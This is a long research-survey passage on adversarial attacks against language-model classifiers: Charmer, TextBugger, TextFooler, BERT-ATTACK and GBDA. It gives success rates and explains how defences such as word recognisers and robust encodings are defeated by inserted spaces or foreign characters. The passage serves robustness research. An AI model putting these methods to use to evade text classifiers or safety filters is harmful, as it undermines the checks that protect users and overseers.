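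Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked similarity with a second language model, not with human readers. Their altered sentences scored between 0.85 and 0.94, where 1 means identical, but these scores don't rule out cases like "Got". The altered sentences often failed to fool other models. The highest success rate was 55.48%, for MNLI sentences built against BERT and then given to RoBERTa, and the rate was far lower on some other tasks. If most of the edits had changed the meaning for everyone, more of them should have fooled both models.

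Training can reduce the damage without any change to the tokenizer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 sentences that Charmer had altered with one edit. Charmer's one-edit success rate then fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, averaged over five training runs, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. The tokens had therefore contained enough information to label many of the altered sentences correctly, but the original BERT had not learned to use it.

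### How an unknown token can protect a model

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that unknown tokens can hinder an attacker as well as help one. They attacked sentiment classifiers on the film reviews that SST-2 is drawn from, using four kinds of edit: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and replacing one with a neighbouring key. The attacker could not change a word's first or last letter, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters. People who checked 50 successful attacks judged that 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

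The table gives accuracy when the attacker chooses the most damaging edit. The first three classifiers are LSTM networks that differ in how they receive text, and the last is BERT.

| What the classifier receives | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
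| WordPiece tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT performs best of the four models without an attack but falls well behind the whole-word model after one edit. The attack success rate with one edit is about 49% for BERT and about 26% for the whole-word model, counting only the reviews that each model had labelled correctly before the attack.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that the attacker has fewer options against a dictionary of whole words. An attacker who adds one letter somewhere between the first and last letters of "beautiful" can produce 201 different strings. Hardly any are in the dictionary, so the whole-word model replaces nearly all of them with the same unknown token, and the attacker can do little more than delete the word. WordPiece splits each of the 201 strings differently, which gives the attacker 201 inputs to try.

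An attacker needs only one try to succeed, so the number of tries matters a great deal. If each input had an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 201 tries would succeed 87% of the time. The true gap is smaller because real misspellings of the same word are not independent, and deleting "beautiful" from a review is much more damaging than a typical misspelling, but the attacker against BERT always has more options.

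To measure this choice, Pruthi and colleagues define a system's sensitivity as

sensitivity = number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier ÷ number of altered sentences tried,

averaged over sentences. In the "beautiful" example, sensitivity is about 0.5% for the whole-word model and 100% for BERT.

One weakness of comparing the four classifiers is that BERT differs from the others in far more than its tokenizer. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with a defence are more convincing because they keep BERT the same throughout. The defence is a word recogniser, a small network that processes a misspelled sentence before BERT does and predicts the intended word at each position. It uses each word's first letter, its last letter and the unordered set of letters in between. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words, and it predicts "unknown" for anything else. Pruthi and colleagues tried three back-off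 rules, which determine what BERT receives in that case.

| Back-off rule | Words predicted wrongly | Sensitivity | BERT, no attack | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the word on as written | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a second recogniser that knows 78,000 words | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace it with the word "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

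Replacing every unrecognised word with "a" discards more information than the other rules but gives the highest accuracy under attack. The word "a" then serves as an unknown token. This rule does better than a second recogniser that makes far fewer mistakes, and Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity mattered more than error rate among the recognisers they compared.

Discarding unknown words lowers accuracy when those words matter. On 200 examples from MRPC, GLUE's paraphrase task, the "a" rule lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because it changed names that had been spelled correctly. Passing unknown words on as written did not lower accuracy on the same text. Under two edits, the two rules gave almost the same accuracy, 82.5% and 81.5%.

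These results help to explain why Charmer seldom needed [UNK]. All an attacker can do to a word with a character that BERT cannot represent is turn it into [UNK]. The characters that BERT can represent offer hundreds of other ways to change the word, and some of them do more damage.

### Shared encodings and exact robustness

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, took the same idea further. They deliberately gave different words the same code, so that a typo would usually leave the code unchanged. Their method works as follows:

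1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that a permitted typo could turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked, because adding a letter to one or dropping a letter from the other can produce "aut".
2. Sort the words into groups, keeping linked words together where possible.
3. Replace every word in a text with the most frequent word in its group.
4. Replace a misspelling with the code of the most frequent word that it could have come from. If it could not have come from any of the 100,000 words, replace it with [MASK], BERT's token for a hidden word.
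5. Train BERT on texts converted in this way.

Step 2 involves a compromise. If all linked words share a group, typos can never change a code, but chains of links pull unrelated words together and the model cannot tell them apart. Jones and colleagues therefore balance two quantities. Stability is

−Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|,

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that the permitted versions of w can receive. The best possible value of |B(w)| is 1. The other quantity, fidelity, falls when several frequent words share a group. Grouping "at" with the much rarer "abet" costs little fidelity, because the model can treat nearly every instance as "at".

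Robustness can be computed exactly when each sentence has few possible encodings. Jones and colleagues allow one typo in every word, which gives even "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions, far too many to run BERT on all versions of every test sentence. But 66% of SST-2 sentences have only one possible encoding, whichever of these typos the attacker chooses, and most of the rest have only a few. Testing every encoding gives the true worst-case accuracy, whereas an ordinary attack might miss the edit that works.

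On SST-2, the encodings gave 83.1% accuracy without an attack and 80.7% in the worst case. On QNLI the figures were 76.6% and 71.9%, on MNLI 69.1% and 62.8%, and on RTE 59.2% and 49.8%. Ordinary BERT scored higher on every task without an attack, with 93.8% on SST-2 and 84.6% on MNLI, but a fairly simple search for typos reduced those scores to 8.7% and 0.7%. The search used only English letters, so unknown tokens did not contribute to the drop.

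### When the attacker may use other characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five rules that both defences assume an attacker follows: edit no word twice, leave each word's first character alone, leave its last character alone, skip words of fewer than four characters, and use only lower-case English letters. They built each defence for SST-2 and attacked it with Charmer, first under all five rules and then with one rule lifted at a time.

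| What the attacker may do | Success against Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | Success against Jones and colleagues' encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all five rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Use other characters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Edit first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Edit last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Edit a word more than once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Edit short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
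| Anything | 100% | 100% |

Under all five rules, Charmer succeeds against the model defended by the encodings on about 7 of the 732 sentences that the model had labelled correctly. Under the same rules, it succeeds on 96.65% of sentences against BERT with no defence. When Charmer can use characters other than lower-case English letters, it succeeds against the defended model on 718 of the 732 sentences. The encodings therefore give nearly complete protection against an attacker who follows the rules, but almost none against one who can use other characters, such as a percent sign.

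Jones and colleagues' encodings fail because their table of typos covers only letters inside a word. The program doesn't recognize a string containing a foreign character as a typo of any known word, so it replaces the string with [MASK]. An attacker can use this to blank out any word. A homoglyph missing from BERT's vocabulary has a similar effect. In one of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' examples, changing the first letter of "charming" to "æ" turns the word into [MASK].

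Spaces do at least as much damage. Both defences treat any text between two spaces as a word and try to correct it. When Charmer replaced the "u" in "astounding" with a space, the encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". The recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running". These corrections do more harm than leaving the words blank would, because they give BERT ordinary words with unrelated meanings.

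The results were similar on the other tasks. Against the encodings, permitting other characters raised Charmer's success rate from 1.05% to 94.62% on QNLI and from 2.93% to 96.63% on MNLI. Against the recogniser, the rate rose from 43.05% to 65.53% on QNLI and from 87.39% to 97.90% on MNLI, where the recogniser offered little protection even without those characters.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that such defences give a false sense of robustness. A success rate of 0.96% might well give readers that impression, but the criticism is a little harsh on Jones and colleagues, who state exactly which typos their guarantee covers. The guarantee held up well against those typos, but it covers far fewer changes than a person can type. It leaves out inserted spaces, for example, which the original TextBugger attack used before the encodings existed.

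RTE shows how a low attack success rate can be meaningless even within the rules. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' version, the encodings reduced accuracy on unaltered RTE examples to 48.74%. RTE has two answers that are about equally common, so a program that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, and no attack could change its output. Judged by attack success rate alone, that program would be perfectly robust. The same goes for a tokenizer that turned every word into [UNK]. Treating more text as identical makes a system harder to attack but also less capable, so a success rate is informative only alongside the accuracy on unaltered text.

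### Models without an unknown token

The [UNK] counts come from one fine-tuned BERT model per task and one version of TextBugger, so they can't show how often other homoglyph attacks depend on unknown tokens. The ablation covers only Charmer on QNLI and doesn't rule out that unknown tokens matter in other attacks. An attacker limited to a few homoglyphs, as in some of the *Bad Characters* experiments, might depend heavily on unknown tokens.

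Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from Meta whose tokenizer uses byte fallback instead of [UNK]. They asked it to classify each text and compared the probabilities it gave each possible answer. Charmer-Fast succeeded on 95.47% of SST-2 examples, 93.51% of QNLI and 97.10% of RTE, with an average of 1.7 to 2.6 edits. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama, it succeeded on 89% to 98%. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how a recent model would do. But they show that an attack can succeed on nearly all examples in GLUE tasks even when the tokenizer can represent any text.

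There appears to be no repeat of the [UNK] count published in 2025 or 2026, though one could easily have escaped notice. Researchers still use BERT as a target. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports that its attack leaves BERT with 0.90% accuracy on the main MNLI test, compared with 7.90% for the older BERT-Attack, and also includes results on SNLI. These accuracy figures don't show whether any of the errors involved unknown tokens. A tester could easily check by running the tokenizer over the altered sentences and counting the [UNK] tokens.

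## Why do rare and misspelled words mislead models that can represent them?

BERT's tokenizer splits most rare and misspelled words into several tokens, and the model has to infer the word from the combination. This is easy if the combination was common in training. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, give the example of "robustness", which becomes "robust" and "##ness". Both pieces mean much the same here as in other words. Splitting a word misleads the model when the pieces have little to do with the word and rarely appeared together in training.

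Suppose a WordPiece vocabulary contains "sweet", "sw", "od", "##ee", "##or", "##ifer", "##ous", and every letter with and without the "##" mark. A common word, a rare near-synonym and a typo then split as follows.

| Word | Tokens | What training has taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| sweet | sweet | the word itself, from every sentence that contained it |
| odoriferous | od, ##or, ##ifer, ##ous | the pieces, from other words, but hardly the sequence |
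| sweey | sw, ##ee, ##y | the pieces, from other words, but probably never the sequence |

How much a typo changes the tokenizer's split of a word depends on which vocabulary entries match the misspelling. Sun and colleagues give the example of "applee", where the split hardly changes. But when they change the last letter of "inspire" to a "d", the word becomes "ins", "##pi", "##rd", because "ins" is the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning.

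*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that calls a film "smart sweet and playful", which RoBERTa labels positive with 99.9% confidence. When an attack called PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", RoBERTa labels the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The label may have changed because the new words were rare in the model's training data, or because the model is worse at interpreting reviews than its accuracy suggests. The negative label may also be correct, since "impertinent" means rude and "odoriferous" means smelly. A person who saw only the altered review might also be unsure how to label it.

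### How TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK choose substitutes

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The attacker needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. The program works as follows:

1. It ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextBugger does. If a deletion changes the label, the ranking also counts the rise in confidence for the new label. The program then drops function words such as "the".
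2. For the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech.
4. It tries each candidate in the sentence and discards those that change the sentence too much, according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors for comparison.
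5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that does the most damage and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler's procedure does not depend on how the tokenizer splits a candidate word. If it selects fragmented words, either those words mislead the model more or the lists of synonyms contain many of them.

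*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from BERT, which learned in pre-training to predict hidden words from their context. The attack first ranks words by replacing each one with [MASK]. It then runs the unmasked sentence through BERT and takes the K most likely tokens at each position. For a word that is a single token, those K tokens are the candidates, minus function words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms.

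A word split into t pieces is harder to replace because BERT proposes K candidates for each piece, which makes K^t combinations. With K = 48, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. BERT scores how plausible each combination is, and the program keeps the best K and joins their pieces into words.

Li, Ma and colleagues call BERT's tokenizer BPE, although it is WordPiece. The error doesn't affect the number of combinations, but anyone trying to reproduce the splits with BPE merges would get different pieces for some words.

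Fragmentation seems to explain little of BERT-ATTACK's success. A substitute for a single-token word is normally a single token too. When the researchers made the attack skip words that are split into several tokens, it still reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 14.7%, compared with 11.9% for the full attack. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, the figures were 7.1% and 5.1%.

### Results on SNLI

The first sentence in each SNLI example is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and each attack alters one of them. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 89.4%.

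| Attack | Altered sentence | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | hypothesis | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| TextFooler | premise | 20.8% | 33.4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | hypothesis | 7.4% | 12.4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | premise | 16.1% | 9.3% |

TextFooler's 4.0% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 95.5%. The average hypothesis has eight words, so the attack changed about one and a half words per hypothesis. These results are from 2019 and 2020 and used a BERT model with 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They mattered because readers took them to show that models with near-human scores on entailment did not understand the sentences.

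Changing one word in such a short sentence can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running in a red hat. The premise implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model is right to change its answer from "implies" to "neither". In one of Li, Ma and colleagues' MNLI examples, the hypothesis says that all of the rooms have balconies, and the premise changes from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". BERT switches from "contradicts" to "neither", which is a defensible answer for both versions.

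TextFooler's similarity check should filter out such cases, but it has little effect on SNLI. When Jin and colleagues removed it, accuracy after the attack fell from 4.0% to 3.6%, and average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.44. They suggest that the sentence encoder is insensitive to changes in meaning when sentences are short.

Both groups checked their attacks with human judges. In Jin and colleagues' test on 100 SNLI examples, people gave the altered and original versions the same label 85% of the time. In Li, Ma and colleagues' test on MNLI, human accuracy fell from 90% on original examples to 70% on altered ones. If every disagreement on SNLI arose because the alteration changed the correct answer, TextFooler's success rate there would fall from 95.5% to about 81% (0.85 × 95.5%), so most of its successes would still be valid.

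### Do the substitutes keep the meaning?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) later got much worse ratings in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by asking whether the changes preserved the meaning. They chose this question because people tend to call two long texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28. In one example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples, including errors that people almost never make.

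Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute to 0.9, where 1 means identical vectors. The original minimum was 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues' paper and 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. They also raised the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98 and had the grammar checker reject any substitute that introduced an error. People now rated the changes to film and business reviews at about 4.

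| Version of TextFooler | Success on SNLI | Success on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Stricter | 7.2% | 14.8% |

When the new rules were removed one at a time, the attack's success rate on SNLI rose from 7.2% to 69.8% without the word rule, 31.2% without the sentence rule, and only 9.0% without the grammar check. The bad grammar that made the altered sentences look odd therefore did little to fool BERT.

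The stricter version probably understates the problem. People rated meaning only on the reviews, so the SNLI result relies on thresholds tuned to other kinds of text. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that such high thresholds also reject many substitutes that people would accept. The share of SNLI examples that a valid synonym attack could flip must lie between 7% and 95%, a range too wide to be very informative.

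Hauser and colleagues argue most strongly against these attacks. They tested TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-ATTACK and BAE on Yelp and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. BAE, like BERT-ATTACK, takes its substitutes from BERT. For each attack, they showed crowd-workers 100 substitutions with a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each substitution from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

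| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

An attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every change is valid, and they estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that people accept. For TextFooler q is about 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, but an attack that changes three has a chance of only 1.4%. Averaged over attacks of all lengths, between 96% and 99% of successful attacks come out as invalid, depending on the method.

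An adversarial example has to keep the correct answer, but not the exact meaning. Changing "gripping" to "funny" in a film review changes its meaning, but the review is still positive. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label film reviews that TextFooler had altered, 92% got the same label as the original. So most of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues count as invalid could still have caused genuine model errors. Their data also don't include SNLI or any GLUE task.

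Hauser and colleagues found a fault in TextFooler that doesn't depend on human ratings. The attack compares each new version of a sentence with the previous version, not the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When they made the attack compare each version with the original at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

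### Does rarity do the damage?

Most of these attacks use rare words as substitutes. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and substitute words occurred in the model's fine-tuning data, and the table shows the median counts.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, substitute | Yelp, original | Yelp, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
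| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

BERT-ATTACK is the exception. It succeeded on 79% of AG News examples and 93% of Yelp examples using fairly common substitutes, so an attack doesn't need rare words. But people rated its substitutes lower than TextFooler's for preserving meaning. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-ATTACK's loose similarity rules let it find more damaging words, while the other attacks are limited to closer synonyms and rely on words the model hasn't learned.

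The words BERT-ATTACK inserts also tend to be associated with the wrong label. On Yelp, which has two labels, 75% of the words it removed were relatively more frequent in reviews with the correct label, compared with only 36% of the words it inserted. A classifier that only counted words would make the same errors.

Mozes and colleagues ran experiments that allow a more direct test, although they don't present the experiments that way. They attacked RoBERTa with two simple baselines as well as the published attacks. Both baselines replace randomly chosen words with synonyms from a dictionary. One also chooses the synonym at random, while the other chooses the synonym that most reduces the model's confidence.

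| How the baseline picks the synonym | Log frequency on SST-2, original and substitute | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| At random | 5.4 and 2.1 | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Most damaging | 5.4 and 2.1 | 68.9% | 41.5% |

RoBERTa loses six to eight points when rare substitutes are put in random places, and far more when an attacker chooses among equally rare words. Rarity may make a model easier to fool, but it doesn't explain which synonyms succeed. The random baseline also shows that most dictionary synonyms are rare, so an attack will insert rare words whether or not their rarity helps.

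Rare words seem to matter more than unknown words in models with whole-word vocabularies. Mozes and colleagues attacked such a model with PWWS on IMDb, reducing its accuracy to 10.2%. Replacing the unknown words with related words from the vocabulary raised accuracy to 27.4%. Replacing all rare words with more frequent synonyms raised it to 70.2%.

Both groups counted words, not tokens. A word that is rare in AG News may still be a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so their word frequencies are only indirect evidence about fragmentation. Comparing attack success for substitutes that are equally rare but split into different numbers of tokens would separate the effect of fragmentation from that of rarity.

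Hauser and colleagues also showed that many successful attacks are easy to undo. Fine-tuning BERT on text with randomly substituted words reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 52%. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens in the attacked texts with [MASK] then restored the correct label in about 63% of the remaining cases on AG News and 59% on Yelp, averaged over three attacks.

They take this as evidence that BERT is robust, but it also follows from how the attacks work. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so it tends to leave the text barely misclassified, and almost any further change can restore the correct label. An attacker who knew about the masking could keep altering the text until the error was more stable. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the model with their main defence in place, which replaces random words instead of masking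 them.

### How many examples survive human checking?

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the largest attempt to separate valid attacks from invalid ones on GLUE. The researchers applied 14 attack methods, including TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, to five GLUE tasks. Five people labelled each example that passed an automatic filter, and the researchers kept an example if at least four of the five chose its original label. Only about 10% of the generated examples remained.

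In their abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of the other 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators, but their breakdown doesn't support this. The automatic filter removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone judged them, because they failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Neither reason makes an example invalid. Of the examples that people judged, annotators didn't agree enough on 30% to 40%, and the majority chose a different label for another 20% to 30%. The remaining 30% to 50% kept their label by strong consensus, which is much more than 10%.

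Misspellings did better than synonyms on MNLI, where the filters removed 87.1% of TextBugger's successes, compared with 97.6% of TextFooler's and 96.1% of BERT-ATTACK's. Before any filtering, annotators also agreed more about TextBugger's examples, with a score of 0.53, compared with 0.24 for TextFooler and 0.32 for BERT-ATTACK, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. This makes sense because a reader can usually tell which word a typo stands for, whereas a bad synonym is a different word.

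A large version of BERT averaged 33.7% on the finished benchmark, compared with 85.8% on ordinary GLUE. So BERT mislabels many altered sentences that people label easily. The score doesn't measure how often BERT would fail on such sentences in general, because the researchers selected examples that had already fooled a BERT model and two RoBERTa systems.

### Rare words in real text

Even if attacks succeed partly through rare words, the errors may still matter, because people do write words like "odoriferous". A model that works only on common words will make errors for its users even without an attacker.

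Rare words are an unreliable sign of attack, as results from Mozes and colleagues' detector show. The detector replaces each rare word with a more frequent synonym and flags the text if the model's confidence in its original label drops sharply. On SST-2, it caught 65.6% of PWWS attacks against RoBERTa but also flagged 11.4% of unaltered reviews. At those rates, if one review in a hundred were an attack, only about one in 18 flagged reviews would be an attack. On the longer IMDb reviews, it caught 76.4% of attacks and flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews.

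Valid attacks with synonyms are also possible. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, a 2021 study by members of the same group, people wrote many adversarial examples by replacing words without changing the meaning. Their examples read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but people needed far fewer tries.

Many of TextFooler's and BERT-ATTACK's successes on SNLI involve changed meanings, and loose rules inflate both attacks' success rates. But enough examples remained valid when people checked them to show that BERT had a real weakness. The size of that weakness on SNLI is still unknown because none of these groups had people check a large sample of attacked SNLI pairs for changed answers.

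### Typos on SST-2 and SQuAD

Attacks that use typos mostly avoid the dispute over whether an attack has changed the meaning of the text. Sun and colleagues tested BERT with keyboard errors that people could make, such as doubled letters, swapped letters and neighbouring keys. Their program uses the model's gradients to find the words with the most or least influence on the prediction, tries various typos in those words, and keeps a damaging one. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, where BERT scored 92.9% without typos.

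| Typos per sentence | In the most influential words | In random words | In the least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

The paper also gives a slightly different figure, 70.3%, for one typo in the most influential word, and uses that figure in its text. Ten typos in random words bring accuracy well below the 50% or so of a coin toss. This shows that the program is still searching for harmful typos, so careless typing would do less damage.

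Sun and colleagues suspect that typos mislead BERT because it splits words into pieces. To test this, they gave the typos to two other classifiers, one that uses vectors for whole words and one that also uses vectors for short strings of characters. One typo reduced the accuracy of each by about six points, compared with more than 22 for BERT. But the program had chosen the typos to fool BERT, so BERT was bound to do worst, and the classifier with character information did hardly better than the one without it. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of splitting words. *CharBERT* (2020) provides somewhat better evidence. It reports that BERT's performance fell by more than 30% on misspelled test sets, and that a version of BERT with added character information lost less.

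Sun and colleagues put one typo in each SQuAD question and left the passage unchanged. Exact match is the share of answers that fully match a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Typo in the question | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| In the least influential word | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| In a random word | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| In the most influential word | 23.6 | 45.9 |

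A typo in even the least influential word halves the exact-match score, whereas on SST-2 it lowers the score by about one point. One likely reason is that the model finds the answer partly by matching words in the question to words in the passage. A misspelled name in the question no longer has the same tokens as the correctly spelled name in the passage.

Sun and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more brittle at answering questions than at judging sentiment, but their comparison may exaggerate the difference. Their search stops when the prediction changes, which on SST-2 means the model gives the opposite label. A 150-token passage in SQuAD has 11,325 possible answer spans, so if they used the same rule there, an answer that gained or lost one word would count as a change. The scores suggest that this happened. F1 is about 8 points above exact match without typos and about 26 points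 above it with a typo in the least influential word, so many of the "wrong" answers must have overlapped with the right one.

### From token positions back to text

SQuAD answers carry a further risk that classification doesn't have. BERT doesn't write an answer but picks a start token and an end token in the passage. A program then has to find the text between those positions, and the scorer compares it with the reference answer. F1 is calculated as

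F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

Suppose a model must use a passage containing "Norwegian monks built the abbey" to answer who built it, and the reference answer is "Norwegian monks". An attacker swaps two letters in the passage to make "Norwegain", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

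| What the model picks | Text that the program returns | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete answer | Norwegain monks | 0 | 0.50 |
| The answer from the second piece onwards | wegain monks | 0 | 0.50 |
| The last word only | monks | 0 | 0.67 |

The model in the first row locates the answer exactly, but it scores zero on exact match and lower on F1 than a model that found only half of the answer. The test is at fault because it compares misspelled text with a correctly spelled reference. A tester who alters passages should either leave the answer words alone or update the reference.

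In the second row, the program returns part of a word because it maps tokens to individual characters. Some programs map each token to the whole word that contains it and would return "Norwegain monks". Two testers with the same model could therefore report different answers.

The program has to record where each token came from in the original text, because uncased BERT's tokenizer removes capitals, accents and invisible characters, and joining the tokens wouldn't restore them. If it measures positions in the cleaned text but cuts the answer from the original, one invisible character earlier in the passage shifts the start and end of the answer by one character, so the program returns "Norwegian monk" instead of "Norwegian monks". Fragmentation also adds tokens to the passage. BERT can take at most 512 tokens at once, so in a long passage with many typos, the answer may fall outside the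 section that the model is reading.

None of this explains Sun and colleagues' results, because their passages were unaltered. It matters for attacks that edit the passage itself.

### Typos in newer models

Ordinary typos affect newer and larger models less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models of different sizes at a typo rate of 10%. Averaged over several tasks and languages, the small models in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of their score on clean text, and the large ones lost 3.7%. Training the models to follow instructions improved their scores but did not seem to make them more robust. According to *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), which reviews earlier tests, GPT-4 was almost as resilient to misspellings as humans are.

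These results aren't directly comparable with Sun and colleagues', because a fixed rate of typos is a much milder test than a search for the most damaging typo. Charmer's high success rates against Llama 2-Chat came from such a search. How well the best current models handle everyday typing doesn't show whether they would withstand one.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) suggests how models read fragmented words. In its experiments, language models trained on ordinary tokens receive text as single characters. Their internal vectors come to represent the original words, which later layers then use. The recovery begins in the early layers, where characters of the same word exchange information through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions. A misspelled word is harder to recover than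 a correctly spelled word that has been split up, because some of its letters are wrong. But these experiments indicate that splitting a word need not destroy its meaning if the model has learned to put the pieces back together.

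## Does an attack on token IDs count if no text produces those tokens?

Some attacks choose tokens directly and can produce a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from any text. An attacker who can only type text cannot send that sequence to the model. To find out whether such an attack works, a tester has to turn the tokens back into text, tokenize that text, and check whether the model still errs. Researchers call this round trip retokenization.

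### Why the search runs on tokens

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each number inside the model would change the model's error. Using the gradient is much faster than trying candidates one at a time. But the attacker can't compute a gradient for the text itself, because letters aren't numbers and a tokenizer's splits don't change by small amounts. The first numbers that have a gradient are the embeddings, which represent tokens, so the attacker works on tokens.

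The simplest method estimates what would happen if one token replaced another:

estimated rise in error = (e(new) − e(old)) · g,

where e is a token's embedding and g is the gradient at that position. Suppose embeddings had only two values, the old token's were (1, 1), and g were (0.5, −1). A new token at (2, 0) would raise the error by about 1.5, and one at (0, 1) would lower it by about 0.5. A single gradient calculation gives these estimates for every vocabulary entry at every position.

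The estimate is rough, because embeddings can be far apart and the gradient describes only small changes. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced a more gradual search called GBDA. It works as follows:

1. Make a table of scores with one row per position in the text and one column per vocabulary entry. At the start, the original tokens have high scores and all others have zero.
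2. Add random noise and convert each row into weights that sum to 1.
3. At each position, give the model a weighted mixture of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.
4. Adjust the scores to make the model err, with penalties for unnatural text and for changes in meaning. Repeat this 100 times.
5. Draw ordinary tokens at random according to the final scores, up to 100 times, and stop when the model misclassifies a draw.

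For a text of 40 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the table has about two million scores. The mixtures in step 3 don't correspond to any text, since a sentence can't contain 70% of one word and 30% of another. Step 5 produces real tokens, but the procedure doesn't require them to be the ones the tokenizer would produce for the same text.

### When joined pieces split differently

Suppose a WordPiece vocabulary contains "lo", "low", "##er", "##est", "##wer" and "##west". The original text contains "lower", which the tokenizer splits into "low" and "##er". An attack replaces one or both of these tokens.

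| Tokens that the attack chooses | Text | Tokens that the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| low, ##est | lowest | low, ##est |
| lo, ##west | lowest | low, ##est |
| lo, ##wer | lower | low, ##er |

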